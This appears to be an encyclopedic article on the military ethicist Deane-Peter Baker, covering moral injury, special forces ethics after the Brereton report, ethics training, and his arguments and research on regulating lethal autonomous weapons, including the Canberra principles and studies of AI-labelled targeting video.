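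Baker's remedy is a framework that leaders can use to connect the two sets of values. He builds it from psychological research and a revised version of what he calls the "Just War Continuum". In an interview about the book on the podcast The Voices of War, he also discussed "ethics inhibitors", moral drift and "disciplined disobedience". He returned to disobedience in a 2024 article, co-written with N. Townsend, on Jack Hinton, a New Zealand sergeant who won the Victoria Cross in Greece in 1941 after ignoring an order to retreat. He also presented the book's argument to psychiatrists in a 2022 conference paper on moral injury.

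The gap between a soldier's own morality and the professional ethic cannot explain all moral injury. A soldier who murders a prisoner usually violates both, so bringing the two closer together would not have protected him. And sometimes the profession should change rather than the soldier, because a recruit's discomfort can be a sign that the profession permits something it shouldn't.

### Special forces and the Brereton report

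Around 2014 Baker was invited to teach an ethics session to Australian special forces soldiers. He looked for earlier work on the ethics of special operations but, as he recalled in UNSW's *Are military special operations ethical?* (2023), "essentially found nothing". He had written a chapter in 2011 on the Israeli naval commandos who boarded the *Mavi Marmara*, a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza. In 2017 he published on leadership in special forces, and in 2018 on advising foreign troops from a distance.

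The subject became a national issue on 19 November 2020, when the chief of the ADF released the findings of the Brereton report, the official inquiry into alleged war crimes by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. According to Australian Book Review, Paul Brereton and his team spent more than four years on the inquiry, interviewed 423 people, examined more than 20,000 documents and produced a 3,251-page report. They found credible evidence of 39 murders of Afghan civilians and prisoners, committed or instigated by special forces soldiers. These findings were not criminal convictions.

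The inquiry also looked at what soldiers had learned about ethics. According to Baker and colleagues' summary, almost all the teaching about complex and ambiguous situations had gone to officers, who were largely absent from the events in the report. The most junior soldiers in special forces often make the life-and-death decisions, but they had received little more than specific legal guidance. They told the inquiry that this guidance was confusing and did not match their experience of operations. The report recommended teaching with cases from the soldiers' own service and country, so that they understand how "good guys" come to do bad things.

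In response, Special Operations Command chose Baker to develop its ethics education and training. He was an obvious candidate because he already taught its soldiers and few other scholars had worked on the subject.

A better way of reasoning about hard choices would probably not have prevented the alleged murders. The first chapter of *Key Concepts* distinguishes ethical dilemmas, in which it is hard to know what is right, from tests of integrity, in which a person knows what is right but finds it hard to do. Whether to shoot a prisoner is not a dilemma. *Soldiers breaking windows*, an essay on the Defence website The Forge, warned that the ADF was in danger of "applying an educational solution to a behavioural problem" and proposed changing soldiers' practical training to prepare them for the pressures of the battlefield.

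Baker had accepted part of this point years earlier. In *Enhancing Ethical Performance in Military Forces Through Embedded Excellence*, Baker (2014) listed four things that ethical behaviour requires: noticing a moral question, judging it well, wanting to do what is right and having the toughness to do it. A method like triangulation mostly improves judgement. For the rest, he proposed training a small number of respected fighters as experts in ethics and spreading them through ordinary units, as the US Army does with graduates of its Ranger course. Candidates would have to pass hard physical and military tests, because soldiers would ignore an "ethics geek". He called the scheme the Joint Ethics Development Initiative, or JEDI, and admitted that the name was unfortunate in Australia, where a group of soldiers accused of predatory sexual behaviour had called themselves the "Jedi Council".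 The scheme relies on the influence of admired soldiers, which can also encourage wrongdoing if the most admired soldier in a patrol breaks the law.

Baker's main work on the subject is *The Ethics of Special Ops* (2023), written with Herbert and Whetham. They asked whether special operations need moral rules of their own. According to Lupo's (2024) review, they found, with a few caveats, nothing in such operations that the just war framework cannot handle. Whetham explained that the laws and norms for conventional forces are robust and flexible enough for special forces too. Herbert thought the principles might still be harder to follow in special operations, given the well-known moral failures of Australian, British and American special forces.

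The book covers raids, recoveries, reconnaissance and support for rebels. A reconnaissance patrol may be so important to a campaign that its leader is tempted to accept more harm to civilians than he otherwise would. The chapter on rebels applies agency theory, which Baker had earlier used to analyse private military companies. A state that arms a rebel group may choose badly because it cannot tell beforehand which groups are reliable. A group with a powerful sponsor may also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

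In 2025 the three authors returned to the Australian case in "A Tale of Three Atrocities: Revisiting the Brereton Report", an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Whetham had contributed to the Brereton inquiry as an assistant inspector-general of the ADF, Baker had designed training in response to it, and Herbert had spent 26 years in special operations.

### Evidence that the training works

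Baker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ADF had replaced ad hoc measures with an ethics doctrine and a single curriculum, taught partly through scenarios in small groups, and that it now matched international best practice in many respects. Baker had helped bring about some of these changes, so he was not a neutral judge. Best practice is also a standard for teaching, so meeting it does not show whether soldiers behave better.

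The article's main proposal was to teach ethics through simulation, including virtual reality, which extended the invented scenarios Baker had recommended in 2012. It cites research in mining, where immersive training reduced injuries by 65 per cent. That result is little evidence that simulation would help a soldier who sees a comrade about to kill a prisoner, because he has to act against his friends, while a miner who spots a loose roof has every reason to act on what he knows. The three authors themselves called for careful research and a "comprehensive evidence base".

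Baker now directs the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network (MERLIN), which opened at UNSW Canberra in November 2023. Dobos is one of its two associate directors, and it has members at military academies from Annapolis to Belgrade. UNSW's *MERLIN* describes the lack of empirical research on how soldiers make ethical decisions as arguably the most significant gap in the field, and the lab is meant to help fill it. Its current and planned projects include studies of whether thermal imaging, or the skulls and other "death symbols" that some units wear, affect soldiers' ethical decisions. Such studies could test the view that a bad enough situation can undermine even the strongest character, a view that Whetham's *Military Ethics Education* (2023) takes from the Brereton inquiry.

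Two other projects on the list would measure how effective military ethics education and the decision-making models taught to soldiers are. They could show whether ethical triangulation works better than other methods, or than no method at all. Baker had been teaching triangulation for more than a decade when the lab opened.

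## Autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2026

Baker joined the debate on lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) in 2017, when an official group of government experts first met to discuss them. The group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a ban. According to a 2020 background paper on E-IR, an international relations website, support for a ban came mainly from smaller states and the global South, while the United States, China and Russia showed no sign of backing one. In 2018 France and Germany had proposed a declaration of principles with no legal force as a compromise.

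According to UNSW, Baker sat on the non-partisan International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (IPRAW) from 2017 to 2019. In his 2018 essay *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*, he complained that few people in the debate had a strong grasp of military operations.

### How much control is enough?

Many critics of autonomous weapons want all weapons to stay under "meaningful human control". Baker found the phrase unhelpful, since it is hard to see how "meaningless" control would be control at all. He proposed asking about the "morally appropriate degree of control" instead. More potential for unjustified harm calls for more control, but the setting also matters. Firing a rifle in bursts gives less control over where each bullet lands than firing single shots. Even with the same bullets, this is sometimes acceptable for a soldier in combat but almost never for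 a police officer.

Human Rights Watch had argued that people can recognise a legitimate target by subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language, which machines would miss. Baker replied that a soldier at a checkpoint may be able to do this, but a sniper cannot hear his target, and a pilot who bombs a command post can neither see nor hear the people inside. An army that required such cues before every attack would have to give up nearly all its long-range weapons. He suspected that years of watching counterinsurgency on television had led commentators to wrongly assume that its restraints apply in all wars.

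The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worried instead that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or where or when. She gives it a description of a target, an area and a period of time. The Israeli Harop, for example, can circle over an area until it detects an air defence radar and then dive into it. Arguably, then, the person who activates such a weapon does not intend each attack.

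Baker accepted the description but compared the Harop with a weapon that navies had used since the early 1960s. A helicopter operator who gets a brief sonar contact can launch a Mk 46 torpedo, which homes in on whatever submarine its own sonar finds. If two enemy submarines are nearby and the torpedo hits the one she had not detected, nobody thinks the attack was unintended. Baker concluded that the ICRC's underlying concern was how much a person must know before killing in war. He thought this legitimate, but argued that critics cannot demand more knowledge for autonomous weapons than for weapons they already accept.

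The torpedo example shows that a person can intend an attack without choosing the individual target. It is a less reliable guide to fighting on land, because almost anything that sounds like a submarine is a warship. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones trained to find fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Civilians own fuel canisters too, so by Baker's standard such a drone needs much closer control than a torpedo.

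### The Canberra principles

Baker drew on his earlier subject, private military contractors, for a model of what to do if the Geneva talks failed. Diplomats had tried and failed to ban contractors. The Swiss government and the ICRC then brought states and experts together to write the Montreux Document, which restates the existing law and lists good practices for states that hire contractors. Its drafters agreed not to discuss whether states should hire them at all. The document is not a treaty, but it became influential.

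In April 2019 a group of ethicists, lawyers, technologists and military practitioners met in Canberra to try the same method on autonomous weapons. According to UNSW's page *Professor Deane-Peter Baker*, Baker convened the group, and E-IR's *Author profile* of the group lists him as one of its four steering group members. The group published six principles in E-IR's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* on 15 April 2020.

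The first principle is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons. The second is that humans remain responsible for using them, since machines are not moral or legal agents. Under the next three, people must take account of the effects they can reasonably foresee, autonomy should increase control over the outcome, and the weapons must fit within the normal chain of command. Under the sixth, appropriate use depends on context, much as it did in Baker's 2018 essay. As the risk to civilians rises, permission must come from a more senior commander and closer to the time of the attack. For example, a commander might let a drone hunt for radars for hours over an empty desert, but for only a few minutes over a road full of refugees.

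The legal scholar Thomson Chengeta objected to the method itself. The Montreux drafters could set aside whether states ought to hire contractors, because contractors can obey IHL either way. But Chengeta argued that the dispute over autonomous weapons is partly about whether the weapons themselves are lawful, and that it makes no sense to recommend good ways to use a weapon that may be illegal however it is used. He also rejected the group's claim that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines. People can wrongly do so, he wrote, by building a weapon that makes every critical decision without them, and the law should forbid such designs. He drew here on IPRAW's own distinction between control in use, which may vary with context, and control by design, for which he wanted a fixed minimum. He added that supporters of a ban wanted to outlaw only unrestrained autonomy in functions such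 as choosing and attacking targets, not all autonomy in weapons.

The group had presented its list as a starting point for consultation, and Chengeta acknowledged that later versions might meet some of his concerns. A defender could also reply that the first principle already rules out any weapon that cannot comply with IHL. But someone has to decide which weapons those are before an army uses them, and the principles set no minimum design standard for that decision.

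### Dogs, mercenaries and machines

Baker wrote a book chapter and then a short book on whether armies should have autonomous weapons at all, a question the Canberra group had left aside. In the chapter, *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), he argues that some of the most common objections to these weapons are overstated or misguided, or depend on outside circumstances. He begins the book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), by dismissing comparisons with science fiction, because the Terminator has general intelligence, whereas many autonomous weapons will probably run on fairly ordinary algorithms. He agrees that we have good reason to be very cautious about weapons with general intelligence, but treats them as a separate problem that his case against a ban does not cover.

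Baker prefers to compare autonomous weapons with mercenaries, the metaphorical "dogs of war", and with real dogs. Special forces send "combat assault dogs" into buildings ahead of the soldiers and train them to attack any armed person they find. According to an unconfirmed newspaper report, a British handler in Syria in 2018 sent his dog into a house from which gunmen were firing on his patrol, and the soldiers later found it standing over a man it had killed. If the story is true, the dog selected its own target inside the house the handler had chosen. He knew of no published objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from concern for the dogs.

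The rest of the book deals with trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity. Baker finds that each raises significant problems, but that even together they do not justify a ban.

Machines have no ambitions, so Machiavelli's fear that power would tempt mercenaries does not apply to them. A commander needs to know only whether a machine is reliable, as a handler does with a dog. But faults vary from dog to dog, and a handler can withdraw one that bites the wrong person, whereas ten thousand drones with the same software have the same fault and may all make the same mistake before anyone can correct it. An enemy who learns how to fool one drone can also fool the rest. Shared software has an advantage too, because engineers can put one program through far more trials than any dog could undergo, and then repair every copy.

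Baker thought governments could control private companies partly by punishing them. Nobody can punish a machine, and opponents of autonomous weapons argue that this leaves an "accountability gap" when one kills the wrong person. Dogs are a better comparison than companies, since nobody puts a dog on trial and its handler answers for it. But a handler knows his animal and is usually nearby. Responsibility for a drone is spread among the people who wrote its software, chose its training data, approved it and launched it, and each of them may have acted reasonably. The Canberra principles make people responsible for effects they intended or could have foreseen, but don't settle who answers for effects that were neither intended nor foreseeable.

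Baker's defence of mercenaries who lack a noble motive would also excuse a machine, which has no motives at all. Some opponents say that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity. Baker's comparison with assault dogs is most useful against this objection, because a dog understands dignity no better than a drone does. Still, people may have raised no objection to assault dogs because there are few of them and they seldom kill. Baker also uses the example of an American plan during the Second World War to drop bats carrying small napalm bombs over Japanese cities, where they would roost in wooden houses. The bats would have chosen their own targets, but the example helps Baker less because few people today would defend the plan.

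The comparison is weakest when it comes to refusing orders. A ruler who wants to massacre civilians with soldiers or contractors needs many people to agree to do it, and some may refuse. Dogs need handlers, who can also refuse. With enough autonomous weapons, a handful of people could carry out the same massacre. This is a reason to limit how many autonomous weapons a state may have, though not an objection to all of them, and a comparison with a single dog or mercenary would not reveal it.

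### Libya, Ukraine and a forecast

When the book came out, Baker told UNSW that, according to the UN, autonomous weapons had already killed people in Yemen. The country was almost certainly Libya. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, a UN report (S/2021/229) described how autonomous weapons, allegedly Kargu-2 drones, attacked retreating fighters in Libya's civil war, who suffered significant casualties. LSJ dates the first attacks to March 2021, but this appears to be the date of the report.

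In the same interview Baker predicted that autonomous weapons were unlikely to play "much more than a supplementary role for some time to come", because advanced ones would be expensive and simple ones limited. He expected both problems to ease in the longer term. By June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine was reportedly using autonomous Hornet drones around Mariupol to cut Russia's supply routes to Crimea. If the reports are accurate, autonomous weapons remained supplementary for about four years at most, at least in that war.

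### From wargames to benchmarks

Baker also studied how autonomous weapons might affect urban warfare. Armies fighting in cities often protect their own soldiers by shelling or bombing from a distance, which kills civilians and destroys homes. They might be able to send robots into buildings instead of destroying them. With David Kilcullen, a professor at UNSW Canberra, Baker led a wargame set in 2035 in which Australian forces fought a capable enemy with autonomous weapons. The organisers varied the Australians' equipment and their rules on the use of force. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Can the Robots Save the City?*, which draws on a 2023 chapter by Baker and Jenna Allen, summarises the results.

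When the rules limited artillery, robots gave the Australian side another way to get some of the same effects. The findings suggested that forces would keep a human involved in the decision where they could, but would find full autonomy extremely valuable in intense fighting. The enemy side placed a higher value on targets with people in them, so the spread of robots could make the remaining soldiers more attractive targets. Baker and Kilcullen concluded that autonomous weapons, correctly used, could reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. The game is better evidence of how officers would use such weapons than of how many civilians would die, because nobody could test the machines of 2035.

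In 2024 a team led by Baker won a contract to work on the problem of testing, funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, under its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. DARPA (2024) wants numerical measures of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The contractors are developing software that generates many versions of a scenario, from easy to hard. UNSW is the only university among the seven contractors, which include the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX. Baker's project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", also involves Arizona State University. He told UNSW (2025) that international debate had so far been general, and that his team wanted to assess particular systems. His 2018 idea that control should match the risk does not include a way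 to work out either, and numerical measures of this kind would help to apply it.

Two recent papers show the difficulties. *REBAR* (2026) scores a simulated drone on scenarios made harder or easier by factors such as rain, fog and altitude. The drone identified objects well but scored poorly on not marking targets near civilian bystanders, which is a useful warning against sending it where civilians are likely to be. But fog makes it hard to see, which is a different problem from knowing what one ought to do. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) deals with a moral conflict between protecting one's own forces and keeping harm to civilians proportionate. Its method assumes that the weapon can already score both reliably, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

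The philosopher Peter Asaro, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, doubts that ethics can be quantified. He told The New Republic that people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making poor decisions and learning from them. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, answered that it would be useful to find out whether a computer can capture ethics. DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said he did not know whether the programme's aim was possible.

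### How soldiers use AI labels

Baker and his colleagues have also tested software that advises soldiers but leaves them to decide whether to fire. "Vision AI" draws boxes around objects it recognises on a screen and labels them, for example as a vehicle or a person. Optimists expect it to prevent mistakes, while pessimists fear that soldiers will trust it too much and lose the habit of judging for themselves. UNSW (2023) described a pilot study in which role players acted out scenes in front of a camera on a disabled weapon, while an operator elsewhere watched the labelled picture and decided whether to press the trigger. McLaughlin (2023), in *Gunning for an edge*, reported that cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy took part and that the software was an existing system, Athena AI.

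In 2024, for the main experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 trainee officers to imagine covering a patrol with a remote-controlled gun from 500 metres away. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some clips a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, and in others with a gun or a phone. The researchers added imitation AI labels, which were sometimes wrong, to some of the clips. The labels made no difference for the first 54 participants, so the researchers blurred and darkened the clips for the other 27.

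The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Participants decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time with clear footage and 69.4 per cent with poor footage. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the clear clips was 94 per cent if he held a rifle but 32 per cent if he held a camera. The camera had a long lens, and participants apparently mistook it for a rifle. They were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong.

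Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless thought the trainees were reluctant to shoot. They reported that, with clear footage, 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when the trainees should have held fire, and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. This is hard to reconcile with the camera results. The figures make sense if they instead mean that 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were correct. If so, the trainees shot too readily.

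The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of the labels. In the poor footage of the stranger with the rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. A difference that large would matter in battle, but with 27 participants it could easily be chance. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them of errors, or because people tend to trust their own eyes. They also caution that the labels might matter more in complex or stressful situations.

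Because the trainees relied on their own judgement, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommended always keeping a human in the loop of an autonomous weapon. But a human who ignores a correct label and shoots a photographer is a poor safeguard. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with Baker's wargame, which suggested that full autonomy would be extremely valuable in intense fighting.

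### A narrower ban

*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog on 3 December 2026, called for a ban specifically on autonomous weapons that target people. Baker's most persuasive examples do not count against such a ban, because the Mk 46 attacks submarines and the Harop attacks radars. Of the weapons he discusses, the assault dog is the closest to what the ban would prohibit.
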